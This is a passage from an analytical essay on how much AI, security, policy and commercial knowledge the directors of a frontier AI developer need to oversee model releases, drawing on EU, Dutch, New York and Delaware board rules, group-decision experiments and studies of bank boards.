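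Supporters can also reply that a test of composition determines who may sit on a board and does not change the law on liability. The Centro directors would have been just as liable on a board chosen by a collective test. That is true, but it revives the complaint that directors are liable for decisions nobody required them to understand. The EU avoids this complaint by requiring some understanding from everyone, which a purely collective standard cannot do.

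### One director who knows everything

A board can pass a weak collective test because of a single strong member. Suppose C1 on Board C scores 3 in all four fields and the other four directors score 0 in every field. With n = 1 and c = 3, the board passes. The company would have one real overseer and four directors who vote as C1 advises, or as the executives advise if C1 is away.

Board C could not pass in EU banking. Its four other members would fail the individual test, and one expert is not "a sufficient number" for a discussion. When a bank reviews its board's performance, it must also consider whether one person or a small group dominates decisions. The requirement is weak because nobody has defined "sufficient". NBB calls it best practice to have at least one executive and one non-executive director with specific experience in information technology and security. Since non-executive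 directors count separately, a bank that only follows this advice has one non-executive specialist and no other non-executive with equal expertise to debate them.

Raising n to 2 would help, and would make the board only modestly harder to fill. With five directors and four fields, two people rated 2 or higher in each field means filling eight places. Three directors who are strong in two fields each and two who are strong in one would be enough. On the earlier assumption that one executive in five is strong in any given field, about 18% of executives would qualify for those three seats, against 0.16% who are strong in all four. Such a board could cope with the illness or mistake of any one specialist. But three of its directors could still know nothing about how testers examine a model, and their three votes would be enough to release it.

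## Mixed standards and outside advisers

A mixed standard would close the gap that such a board leaves, because all five directors must meet its basic level. People who find this too demanding reply that a board can hire or borrow people with whatever knowledge its directors lack. Dutch pension funds use a mixed standard, while New York and Delaware law both let boards rely on advisers.

### The Dutch rule for pension funds

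Employers, employees and pensioners nominate people to run Dutch pension funds, and nominees need not know much about investment. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, assesses candidates before they join a board. The Pensioenfederatie, the funds' federation, explains what candidates have to know in its guide to suitable boards, *Handreiking Geschikt pensioenfondsbestuur 2017* (2017). The guide covers seven fields, including pension law, actuarial finance, communication and outsourcing, and has four levels. The sample questions below concern options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something at a set price.

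| Level | What the member can do | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| A | explain the basics in their own words, ask critical questions and know which specialists to consult | What are options? |
| B | hold their own in a discussion with an outside specialist, in one or more fields | Which factors affect an option's price? |
| B-plus | challenge professional asset managers | How does a particular hedging strategy with options work in practice? |
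| E | match an outside adviser in the same field | (none) |

Every member must reach level A in all seven fields. DNB also expects every board to have at least two members at level B or above in each field, and generally two at B-plus on investments. In the earlier notation, f is level A, c is level B and n is 2. EU banking law has a similar double test but does not specify the number. The federation was a little less strict than its supervisor and thought that level A throughout could be enough for a fund in a simple environment.

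Even a professional asset manager at level E must reach level A in the other six fields, so the network defender from the earlier example would have to learn to read a financing plan before taking her seat. British pension trustees have six months to catch up, but DNB stopped giving conditional approvals in mid-2013 and now finds a candidate either suitable or not. The federation therefore urges funds to take on aspiring members, who train, attend board meetings and can sit on committees but have no vote.

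DNB's *Geschiktheidsmatrix pensioenfondsen en premiepensioeninstellingen* (2026), the form on which funds rate their boards, still uses all four of these levels and includes a question about how the board will make up for its weaker fields.

The basic level's demands are less clear than the table suggests. On paper, a member at level A can join any discussion, ask critical questions and form an independent judgement, which would satisfy most supporters of an individual standard. But someone who can say what an option is may be unable to question a fund manager about one. DNB's interviews may well go further than the sample questions. A frontier AI developer copying the rule would face the same temptation to define the basic level as judgement but test only vocabulary, by asking directors what a capability threshold is and never what could make a score misleading.

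### A board of five loses a specialist

Suppose a frontier AI developer applies the Dutch rule to the four fields. Board D has five directors and just enough depth to pass:

| Director | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | deep | deep | basic | basic |
| D2 | deep | basic | basic | deep |
| D3 | basic | deep | deep | basic |
| D4 | basic | basic | deep | basic |
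| D5 | basic | basic | basic | deep |

Then D1 resigns. The board now has one deep director in the technical field and one in security, so it fails in both. A single replacement would have to be strong in both fields. If, as before, one in five executives is strong in each field, and strength in one is independent of strength in the other, only 4% of executives qualify. If D4 instead studied security in depth, the company would need only a technical specialist and 20% would qualify, but D4 might need a year or more.

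The Dutch requirement that members be suitable from the first day makes a sudden departure harder to handle. The Pensioenfederatie's later guide, *Besturen van een pensioenfonds*, advises funds to know about a vacancy at least nine to twelve months ahead, but D1 may give only a week's notice. In practice, Dutch boards do work with a vacancy for a while, and this breach is tolerated if they have started recruiting.

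The best argument for the basic level is what the four remaining directors can do in the meantime. D2 can still examine a test report closely, and D3, D4 and D5 can follow the discussion and notice an evasive answer. If A1 had left Board A, the remaining directors would have had technical ratings of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

If the company had three deep directors in each field, it could lose any one director and still meet the standard. That would fill 12 of the 20 cells in the table, an average of 2.4 fields per director, and very few people are strong in that many. On a board of nine, the average would be 1.3. A mixed standard is therefore much easier for a large board to meet, and a small board may have to accept that any resignation will put it in breach.

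### Whether the costs add up

The collective half of a mixed standard makes recruitment harder, since the company has to find people for the eight deep places, while the individual half mostly takes up directors' time. If reaching the basic level in an unfamiliar field takes five days, Board D needs 60 days of study for its 12 basic cells, or 10 to 15 days for each director. That is a lot to ask of people with other jobs, and they would have to repeat some of it as models change, but it is still small compared with the damage from one badly judged release.

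Combining the two standards also makes it easier for a specialist who spots a fault to persuade the other directors, because they are more likely to understand the warning.

The rule still allows a board much like Board C. If D1 and D2 had deep knowledge of all four fields and the other three directors had only the basics, the board would pass, but if either D1 or D2 resigned, it would be in breach in every field. A company could prevent this by limiting how many fields one director may count towards, say to two, and Board D would still pass.

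Funds can also lose the benefit by adding up members' scores. The example in the Pensioenfederatie's *Document 'beleid samenstellen bestuur'* gives each of eight members 10 points for level A and 15 for level B, then compares the total with the board's own target of 100. The board scores 90 in reinsurance, which means two members are at level B, enough to meet DNB's expectation but not the board's own target, which requires four. But the document also allows lower scores, and members with 5 and 15 points have the same total as two members with 10. A fund that looked only at the total could miss a member who had not reached the basic level.

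### Borrowing expertise in New York and Delaware

Since November 2023, New York has set rules on how boards oversee cybersecurity at the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires the board or one of its committees to have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it, "which may include the use of advisors". The board or committee must also regularly review management's reports and confirm that the security programme has enough resources.

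The clause on advisers could mean that a board whose members know nothing about security complies by hiring someone who does. A stricter reading, that directors need some understanding of their own and advisers help them get it, fits the words better because the understanding has to belong to the board and be enough for oversight. Even so, this is a very light collective standard, because the rule treats the board as one body and doesn't specify a level of understanding or how many members must have it. The revised draft had asked for "effective oversight", according to a summary on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' notes, but the final text omits the word "effective".

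The same regulation sets stricter conditions for other outsiders than for the people who advise the board, who face no such conditions. A firm may hire a chief information security officer from an outside provider, but it stays responsible for compliance and must name a senior employee to direct and oversee the provider. The largest firms must also have independent security audits, by auditors free from the influence of the firm's owners, managers and employees.

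Delaware goes further in protecting directors who rely on others. Under Section 141(e) of its corporation law, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on information, opinions or reports from the company's officers, employees or outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. If A3, the policy specialist, reads a testing firm's report, has no reason to doubt it and votes for release, Section 141(e) gives A3 a defence against a claim of carelessness.

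The reliance defence is sensible, because few people would join a board if they were liable for every specialist's mistake. But a director it protects from liability can still be wrong. It may even slightly reward ignorance, because a director who understands less will find fewer reasons to doubt a specialist's report. In Australia, the Centro directors argued that they had relied on managers and auditors, and the defence failed.

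### The argument against a resident AI expert

The Delaware rule is central to the argument of *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and colleagues, 2026), which three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in April. *Board Oversight of AI* addresses a question many boards now ask, whether to appoint a director who is an AI expert. Some commentators think boards do need one (The D&O Diary, *AI and Corporate Governance*, 2026).

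Gesser and colleagues see several difficulties with appointing an AI expert to the board. Few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualities of a good public company director. Those few have often worked in the technology industry, and may own shares in AI companies or have dealings with suppliers. Appointing an AI expert could also prompt questions about why the board has no expert on, say, cybersecurity or political risk. The other directors may also defer too much to the expert and lose the incentive to learn about AI themselves.

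They recommend that all directors have "baseline AI literacy", and that boards rely on executives such as the chief technology officer, on outside advisers and on regular training and reporting. This sets a low standard for each director and leaves deeper knowledge to people outside the board. However, they write that the difficulties should not put companies off an AI expert who would make an effective director.

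Gesser and colleagues allow an exception for the very small percentage of companies where AI is so fundamental that the board needs an expert. If any company fits that exception, a frontier AI developer does, because its product is a frontier model. The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) takes a similar view, describing directors' duties to monitor AI as applying particularly when AI is a "mission-critical risk".

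The other objections apply unevenly to a frontier developer. It can probably attract AI specialists more easily than a supermarket chain can, so the small pool matters less. Conflicts of interest matter more, since many candidates will have worked for it or for a competitor. The worry about deference applies in full, but using advisers may not avoid it. Directors can defer to a consultant just as readily as to a colleague, and a consultant on call gives them the same excuse not to learn. Unlike a director, an adviser has no vote, which limits the adviser's power but also means that if the directors misunderstand the advice, nobody who understands it takes part in the decision.

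Some boards let people attend without a vote. Dutch funds' aspiring members do so in order to learn. In Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate*, the investor Roosevelt Giles recommends non-voting advisory directors who would sit with the board for 24 months, mainly to supply expertise. He expects some of them to become full directors later.

### Choosing an adviser and judging the advice

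In Delaware, the expert may be chosen "on behalf of" the company, so managers may make the choice. Suppose the executives of a frontier developer want to release a model by spring and hire a firm to review its tests. The firm wants next year's contract too, so it has a reason to please them. Even a truthful review could be useless if the executives ask only whether the tests followed company policy, because the policy might let testers stop after two days. The executives may also decide which version of the model the reviewers see and for how long.

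The board can reduce this problem by having its independent directors choose the adviser, write the questions, set the fee and receive the report before managers do. Facebook's privacy committee has a similar power over its outside assessor. But those directors then need to know enough about testing to write the right questions.

Judging the answer is harder still. A board that cannot assess one adviser might hire two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two work independently and that each warns the board about 80% of faulty releases and, mistakenly, about 20% of sound ones. At least one of them will warn the board about 96% of faulty releases, up from 80% with a single adviser. But they will disagree in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) whether the release is faulty or sound, so a disagreement does not make a fault any more or less likely.

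The board could wait whenever either adviser objects, but it would then delay 36% of its sound releases. Otherwise the directors have to judge which adviser's reasons are better, which is the skill they were trying to hire. Directors don't need to be specialists to do this. A director with a good basic knowledge of AI could ask both advisers how long they tested the model and what result would have changed their minds, and might well see that one had done much more work than the other.

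The Pensioenfederatie's levels seem to rest on the same view. Dutch boards use advisers all the time, and the 2017 guide calls for more investment knowledge so that a board has "countervailing power" against them and does not let experts overrule it. DNB's form lists any outside members of a fund's investment committee separately from the table in which the fund rates its own board, so the fund can use their knowledge but cannot count it as the board's.

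Outside advice seems most useful for rare questions, such as how a regulator will read a new statute, and for independently checking the company's own tests. It can also cover a temporary gap in the board's expertise. After D1 resigns, Board D could retain a security specialist to attend its meetings until it finds a new director, and D3 knows enough about security to judge whether the specialist is competent.

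## Whether one expert's knowledge reaches the board's decision

Any rule that leaves deep knowledge to a few directors or advisers depends on the other directors hearing what those people know and acting on it. A security specialist on the board who sees that a release is unsafe can stop it only if enough colleagues vote with her. For about forty years, psychologists have studied whether groups use what their members know, mostly by dividing the facts of a problem among a small group and recording what the group decides.

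### Facts that only one member has

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave students at Miami University in Ohio descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. The students read the descriptions alone, handed them back and then met in groups of four to pick the best candidate. Candidate A had eight attributes that other students had rated as good, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice for anyone with all the facts.

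In 18 groups, every member had all the facts. In the other 39, each member read all four of A's bad attributes but only two of its eight good ones, and no two members read the same two. In one version, the experimenters also divided B's four bad attributes among the members, so each read everything good about B but only one bad attribute. Together the members still had every fact, and the instructions warned them that their descriptions might differ. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the best option looks inferior to each member alone and the group can find it only by pooling what its members know.

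Before the discussion, 67% of the fully informed students preferred A, compared with 25% and 21% in the two versions with divided facts. Discussion widened the gap, to 85%, 20% and 17%, when it should have narrowed it. Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 divided groups that reached a decision.

Only seven divided groups chose correctly, and all seven started with at least two members who already preferred A. No lone supporter in a divided group persuaded the others. These figures are close to what chance would produce. If a quarter of students prefer A, about 26% of randomly formed groups of four will contain two or more supporters (1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³), and 24% of the groups in that version chose A.

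Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by the fact that the more people know something, the more likely one of them is to mention it. Suppose each director on a board of seven has a 40% chance of bringing up a fact they know. A fact that all seven know will come up 97% of the time (1 − 0.6⁷), and a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so facts against it come up less often. After the discussion, members of the divided groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good attributes than before, although most of them had read those attributes at the start.

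The experimenters had expected disagreement to help. In the other version with divided facts, two members of each group read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C, to prevent an early consensus. These groups chose A slightly less often than the groups that leaned towards B as a whole, though the difference was too small to be reliable. A board split between two mistaken views is apparently no more likely to find the right one.

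Discussing facts that only one member knows does help a group decide. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the facts to every member and divided the rest among the three. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

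Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everybody had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. The figure probably compares odds, not success rates. If so, and if 80% of fully informed groups succeed (odds of 4 to 1), groups with a hidden profile would have odds of 1 to 2, or a success rate of about 33%.

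The same account links larger groups, of up to eight members, with longer discussions and more talk about shared facts, but not necessarily with better outcomes. This complicates a mixed standard, because a board of nine can fill its seats for directors with deep AI knowledge more easily than a board of five, but a lone specialist on the larger board may find it harder to get a point across.

### Board members in the same experiment

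Students choosing an imaginary class president may seem a poor guide to how experienced directors decide, so Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran the experiment with 141 paid, professionally trained board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. About three quarters sat on supervisory boards and the rest were executives.

Board members met in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Candidate B had seven good characteristics and three bad ones, while A and C each had four good and six bad. But each member read only a selection of these characteristics, which made B look worse than the other two. Eight other board members had earlier read the complete profiles individually, and all eight picked B.

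Eight of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision (19%) chose B, almost exactly the students' rate. B won in none of the 18 groups where nobody had preferred it beforehand, two of the 16 with one supporter, and six of the eight with two or three. The board members nevertheless rated their confidence in the decision at about 5 out of 7 on average, and the groups that had chosen well were no more confident than the others.

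About half of the groups followed a set procedure, either assigning each member a candidate to speak for or filling in a table of strengths and weaknesses. These groups took longer and felt they had weighed the options better, but 14% of them chose B, compared with 24% of the groups without a procedure. With so few groups, this difference means little, but it does not support using the procedures.

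*Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of advocacy in team decision making, is more encouraging. It reports better decisions when one person had to argue against the group's preferred option, but also more personal friction. It notes that the benefit may shrink when the facts members have in common are more misleading.

The Dutch result gives little support to requiring every director to be competent in AI. The groups failed because members did not pool the facts they held or give them enough weight. Any board member could understand those facts, such as that a candidate "delays decision-making by continuously searching for information", so more knowledge of the subject would not obviously have helped.

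### When one correct person is enough

Choosing a candidate is a matter of judgement, but groups behave differently on tasks with an answer they can check, which psychologists call "intellective" tasks. *Group deliberation*, a teaching text on decision-making, gives the example of working out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as even diamonds and odd hearts. A player who thinks she has found the rule can compare it with the cards on the table, and her teammates can see whether it fits.

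Laughlin and Ellis studied how groups solve mathematical problems in 1986, and set out four conditions under which a person who is right can demonstrate it to the others. When all four hold, a single correct member is generally enough, because colleagues recognise the answer and adopt it. A release decision meets the conditions much less well than an algebra problem does:

| Condition | An algebra problem | A decision to release a model |
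|---|---|---|
| The group agrees on a system of rules | everybody accepts algebra | model testing has few settled conventions |
| The group has enough information | the question contains it | the board may see only a summary of the tests |
| Those who are wrong can recognise the right answer | most students can | depends on what the other directors know |
| The person who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain | a few minutes with a pencil | one item on a full agenda |

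Some technical claims are easy to demonstrate. If a specialist says that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the company can run the test again in front of the directors. Showing that a model cannot do something is far harder. A specialist who suspects that the testers made too little effort cannot prove it during a meeting, but she may be able to by testing for another two weeks and getting a higher score. When a board is in doubt, another test will often be more useful than another hour of discussion, because it can turn a matter of judgement into something lay directors can check.

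A group's beliefs about its task may matter too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, experimenters told some groups of students discussing a murder mystery that the evidence was enough to identify the culprit, and told others that it was not. They reasoned that people who expect a definite answer will search harder for clues that only one of them has. A chair could likewise ask "what would show that this test was adequate?" before asking whether directors are comfortable with the release.

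### Naming the expert

Members of these groups usually did not know who had the missing facts. On a real board, most directors know when a colleague has spent twenty years in network defence, which should make it easier for her to be heard.

In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), members of three-person groups read different versions of a homicide mystery and then chose a suspect together. The researchers proposed that with expert roles, each member would take charge of one part of the evidence and the others would expect to hear about it. A group gains more when everyone knows who the expert is than when only the expert knows, which is the practical lesson of the paper's subtitle, *the importance of knowing who knows what*. In another 1995 experiment, Stewart and Stasser also found that assigning expertise to members helped groups bring out unshared information.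 A skills matrix could show a board who its experts are, if directors consult it before the discussion.

The benefit of naming experts depends on what the experts want. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues told some groups of three to cooperate and others to compete. Naming experts led the cooperating groups to share more of the information that only one member held, and the competing groups to share less. Directors have the same legal duty to the company, but they do not always want the same thing. An investor's representative may want an early release, and a specialist who hopes to become chair may not want to upset the chief executive. Naming that specialist as the board's expert could then make matters worse, because the other directors may take her silence for approval.

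Familiarity among members probably helps as well. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that strangers were best at solving a mystery when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when some members had clues that others lacked. This gives boards a reason to appoint a specialist before a crisis, since one who arrives the week before a release decision may have the right knowledge but be a stranger to the people she has to convince.

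### A model of seven directors

The experiments show that knowledge can get lost, and a simple model can show how much a board loses when it does. Suppose that seven directors must decide whether to release a model, that one answer is right, and that four votes decide. Each director votes independently. The expert votes correctly with probability e, and X is the number of the other six who vote correctly. If the expert is right, the board needs three more correct votes, and if she is wrong, it needs four. So

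P(board is right) = e × P(X ≥ 3) + (1 − e) × P(X ≥ 4).

If the six are guessing, P(X ≥ 3) is 42/64, or 0.656, and P(X ≥ 4) is 22/64, or 0.344. If each of the six is right 65% of the time, the binomial formula gives 0.883 and 0.647. The results are:

| Board | Working | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right 90% of the time, six guessing | 0.9 × 0.656 + 0.1 × 0.344 | 0.625 |
| Seven directors at 65%, no expert | 0.65 × 0.883 + 0.35 × 0.647 | 0.80 |
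| Expert at 90%, six at 65% | 0.9 × 0.883 + 0.1 × 0.647 | 0.86 |
| Everybody follows an expert at 90% | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Everybody follows an expert who is no better than chance | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Expert no better than chance, six at 65% who vote for themselves | 0.5 × 0.883 + 0.5 × 0.647 | 0.76 |

If all directors voted independently, a board with one excellent expert and six ignorant colleagues would do much worse than the expert alone, and also worse than seven moderately informed directors. If the six follow the expert, roughly as supporters of a light collective standard expect, the board does as well as the expert. With these numbers, it then does better even than the seven moderately informed directors voting independently.

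Whether directors should defer depends on how often the expert is right. For directors who can only guess, deferring is better whenever the expert is right more than half the time. For directors who are right 65% of the time, it is better only if the expert is right more than about 85% of the time, the point where e equals 0.883e + 0.647(1 − e). Few boards could tell whether a specialist is right 90% of the time or 75%, because decisions to release frontier models are rare and a board may never learn whether it was right to hold one back. Directors who know nothing about AI have to trust the expert anyway, and have nothing else to rely on if that trust is misplaced.

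Partial deference does better than either extreme. Confidence-weighted majority voting gives each person's vote a weight that grows with their reliability. With these numbers, the expert's vote counts as about three and a half ordinary votes (ln 9 divided by ln(0.65/0.35)), so the board would follow the expert unless at least five of the six others disagreed. It would be right about 91% of the time with the good expert, and 65% with the one who is no better than chance. A sensible way for a board to approximate this is to normally follow the specialist in her own field, but to stop the decision when doubt among the others is strong and widespread.

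### Persuading three colleagues

Directors talk before they vote, so it is worth asking how easily an expert can change minds. Suppose that the expert is right, that the other six start out on the wrong side, and that each of them recognises her sound argument with probability p. She needs three of the six. The chance that she fails is the chance of persuading none, one or two:

- With p = 0.3, she fails with probability 0.118 + 0.303 + 0.324 = 0.744, and so succeeds about 26% of the time.
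- With p = 0.7, she fails with probability 0.001 + 0.010 + 0.060 = 0.070, and so succeeds about 93% of the time.

The expert has the same knowledge and argument in both cases. The difference is whether her colleagues can tell that the argument is good, which is the third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. A specialist can raise p somewhat by explaining well, but training the listeners may be more reliable.

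To win a majority on a board of seven, an outside adviser, who has no vote, must persuade four directors, while two expert directors who agree need to persuade only two of the other five.

| Who makes the sound argument | Votes still needed | Succeeds if p = 0.3 | Succeeds if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser without a vote | 4 of 7 | 13% | 87% |
| One director | 3 of 6 | 26% | 93% |
| Two directors | 2 of 5 | 47% | 97% |
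| Three directors | 1 of 4 | 76% | 99% |

A second specialist nearly doubles the chance of persuading the board when colleagues understand little, but adds almost nothing to it when they understand a good deal. She still protects the board if the first specialist is ill or makes a mistake. A company that cannot find two specialists in a field should therefore put more effort into teaching the other directors.

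### Where the model departs from real boards

The model's least realistic assumption is that directors judge independently. Suppose the six non-experts all take their view from one management presentation, and such presentations are right 65% of the time. The six will vote the same way and always outvote the expert, so the board will also be right 65% of the time, however good the expert is. The model's figure of 0.86 depends on the six making their mistakes independently.

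Shared evidence can also mislead a board whose members all vote sensibly on what they know. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each would therefore vote guilty, although together they know three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones. A model that treats the three votes as independent counts each incriminating fact three times. The group would reach the other verdict only if discussion brought out all five facts.

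The persuasion model assumes that colleagues respond only to sound arguments. If they also accept unsound ones 70% of the time, a confident expert who is wrong will talk a majority out of the right answer as easily as one who is right will talk them out of the wrong answer. Useful training therefore has to make directors better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A course that only makes them more receptive to specialists would increase deference. Colleagues also don't change their minds independently. Once one respected director sides with the expert, others may follow, so the outcome probably depends heavily on whom she convinces first.

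The model also gives the same weight to both kinds of mistake. Delaying a sound AI model costs the company money, while releasing a dangerous one may hurt people who had no say in the decision. A board that takes the second mistake more seriously might let a single specialist delay a release for a few weeks without persuading anyone else. This would also delay more sound models, including any that a mistaken or stubborn specialist objected to.

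### How far laboratory groups resemble boards

The experiments used deliberately difficult problems called hidden profiles, in which the facts that everyone has point to the wrong answer. Many board decisions are not like that. If the papers every director receives already favour the right choice, the board can choose well without much discussion. Nobody has measured how often real boards face hidden profiles, so we can't infer from the 18% and 19% success rates how often boards get things wrong in general.

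However, release decisions do look unusually likely to take this form. Executives who want a release write the papers that every director reads, and those papers naturally make the case for it. The reasons for doubt may be known only to the one director who noticed that the testers had stopped early.

The laboratory groups worked under harsher conditions than boards usually do. Coffeng and colleagues collected the information sheets before the discussion and allowed 15 minutes for it, of which the groups used about 11 on average. They also did not tell participants that their colleagues had read different facts. Directors usually have their papers in front of them, know roughly who knows what, and can postpone a decision, which the groups could not.

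In other respects, speaking up is easier in the laboratory than in a boardroom. The participants had no careers at stake, no chief executive in the room and no reason to fear looking foolish. Real directors may keep quiet because of these pressures, so *How boards manage the tension between cognitive conflict and cohesiveness* asked members of 17 Dutch boards what had kept them from speaking up.

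The largest difference between these experiments and a board is the kind of knowledge involved. In nearly all of the experiments, the unshared information consisted of plain facts that anyone could understand once they heard them. A director's expertise is mostly the ability to interpret facts that the whole board already has. A lay director can read that a model scored 40% on a test and miss that the test was weak, and repeating the number will not help. This expertise is probably harder to pass on than a plain fact, because the other directors have to follow the reasoning. But if they know the speaker is a specialist, they may accept a conclusion without following the reasoning. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, and the answer may well vary between boards.

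### What the standards would have to add

These results give little support to a collective standard that requires only one specialist per field. Lone supporters of the best option rarely prevailed, whether among students or Dutch board members, and in the model a lone expert has about a one in four chance of prevailing when her colleagues understand little. Requiring two specialists would be an improvement, provided that they do not both rely on the same sources. The chair could also ask the specialists for their views in writing before anyone else states a preference, since first preferences largely decided the outcome in both experiments. Rules about composition do not require this, so a board could pass the EU's collective test for banks and still begin each discussion with the chief executive's recommendation.

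The best support for the individual standard comes from the persuasion model, in which a board with better listeners is several times more likely to accept a sound warning. That gain assumes that basic knowledge raises p from about 0.3 to about 0.7, which no experiment has measured for directors and AI. If a short course raised p only to 0.4, the expert's chance of success would rise from 26% to 46%, a worthwhile gain, but she would still be outvoted more often than not. The standard also doesn't make a specialist speak, or stop seven equally trained directors from relying on the same slide.

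Among boards whose directors vote independently, a mixed standard does best, with a 0.86 probability of a correct decision, against 0.80 for seven moderately informed directors and 0.625 for an expert whose colleagues guess. The advantage over the moderately informed board is modest, and a company that had to choose might reasonably decide that six better-informed directors matter more than one excellent one. Full deference to a good expert raises the probability to 0.90, but the same deference produces 0.50 when the expert is poor, so the gain over 0.86 does not justify it.

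An adviser's knowledge is less likely to reach the board's decision than an expert director's, because an adviser must win over a majority without casting a vote. An adviser is also usually absent when the directors begin to disagree. The board can reduce this problem by keeping the adviser in the room until the vote and asking one director to restate the adviser's objections in her own words. If no director can do that, the board has not understood the advice and should probably not vote yet.

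## What studies and company failures show about directors' knowledge

Researchers who study real boards score directors' careers from published biographies and compare the scores with how well the companies did, because they cannot give directors different facts and observe how they vote, as psychologists do in the laboratory. Some studies score the average director's competence, others count the experts on a board, and a few measure how far directors' skills overlap. Most concern banks, partly because the financial crisis of 2007–09 hit many banks at once, which made their losses easier to compare.

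Even banks have few outside directors with banking experience. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020, and counts outside directors as experienced if they had ever held a management job at any bank. At the median bank, one outside director in seven had this experience. In 2007, the year before it collapsed, Lehman Brothers had only one director with banking experience, on a board that included people from theatre and broadcasting. Experienced directors sit on more boards than others do, so Ferreira and colleagues think banks hire few of them at least partly because few are available.

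### The average director's competence

*Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009), the study that regulators' supporters cite most often, used biographies to score 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Each member could earn a point on each of 14 yes-or-no criteria. Three concerned education, six concerned finance (such as having traded or invested in financial markets) and five concerned management. A board's score was the average of its members' scores.

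Hau and Thum could calculate crisis losses for 25 of the banks, and only the finance score was reliably related to them. They calculated that losses were 46% lower where that score was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average one. The true figure is probably nearer 37%, which is still large, because they measured losses in logarithms (e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63).

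A board's average score cannot show whether every director needs to be competent or only the board as a whole. A ten-member board scores 0.6 whether one expert has all six finance points or six members have one point each. Hau and Thum acknowledged that a board's quality need not equal its members' average, but 25 banks were too few to test anything more complicated.

State ownership makes the result harder to interpret. Governments owned most of the shares in 13 of the 29 banks, and these banks lost about three times as much as the private ones, relative to their size. Their boards also included many politicians and officials. Of the members who represented the owners, 2.6% had experience of US financial markets, compared with 20.9% at the private banks. The finance score may therefore partly measure whether a bank was state-owned.

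Hau and Thum tried to rule out the possibility that the link between boards' finance scores and losses came from chief executives choosing weak directors to get a compliant board. They predicted each board's score from state ownership and the share of politicians on the board, neither of which a chief executive could influence, and then related the predicted scores to losses. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if state ownership affects losses solely through the board's finance score. But Hau and Thum mention another possible route, that state banks without a viable business of their own chased profits in risky securities.

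Since 2009, German law has required the members of a bank's supervisory board to have the necessary knowledge collectively, and has let the regulator check their qualifications. To see whether the law had made a difference, the same research group rescored the 17 banks still in the sample in 2023 (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*). Scores had risen only slightly, and most of the boards that were weak in 2008 were still weak. Hau and colleagues blame weak enforcement, because the regulator has rejected very few candidates since 2010.

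They also tabulated the studies that followed theirs, many of which link competence with higher returns. The details vary. In a study of 20 Chinese banks, for example, financial-market experience went with better performance, while education and management experience went with worse performance. The table also omits at least two studies in which boards with more experts took more risk.

### Experts who favour risk

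The omitted studies include one of the best known, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), which found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

An early draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered lenders and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, between 193 and 322 of them a year from 2003 to 2008. An expert was anyone with a career in finance, a finance job at another kind of company, a professorship in a subject such as accounting or business, or a background as a professional investor. Only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers. About a quarter of independent directors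 qualified as experts, and more than a fifth of the banks had none.

Bank share prices fell by 40% on average, and by about a further 5% where the proportion of experts on the board was one standard deviation higher. Once Minton and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as how much each bank had lent against property, this link disappeared in the full sample but remained at the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts also had less capital to absorb losses before creditors or taxpayers had to. The results were similar when the researchers checked only whether a board had at least one expert, which is the weakest version of a collective standard.

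Minton and colleagues offer two explanations for why people who understood the risks might have accepted more of them. Experts may be more comfortable with complicated investments, or they may have seen that the risks were good for shareholders. To illustrate the second explanation with invented numbers, suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 95, so its shareholders' stake is worth 5. A new strategy has an even chance of raising the assets to 110 or cutting them to 85. On average the assets would fall to 97.5, but the shareholders would get 15 if the strategy worked and nothing if it failed, an average of 7.5. A lay director might reject the strategy because it looked complicated, while an expert acting for the shareholders could work out that it was worth an extra 2.5 to them, at the creditors' expense.

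A frontier AI developer's shareholders could be in a similar position, since they too would escape much of the harm. A director who is expert in model testing might use that knowledge to find fault with a worrying result. A competence standard wouldn't prevent this, so rules on independence and directors' duties matter too.

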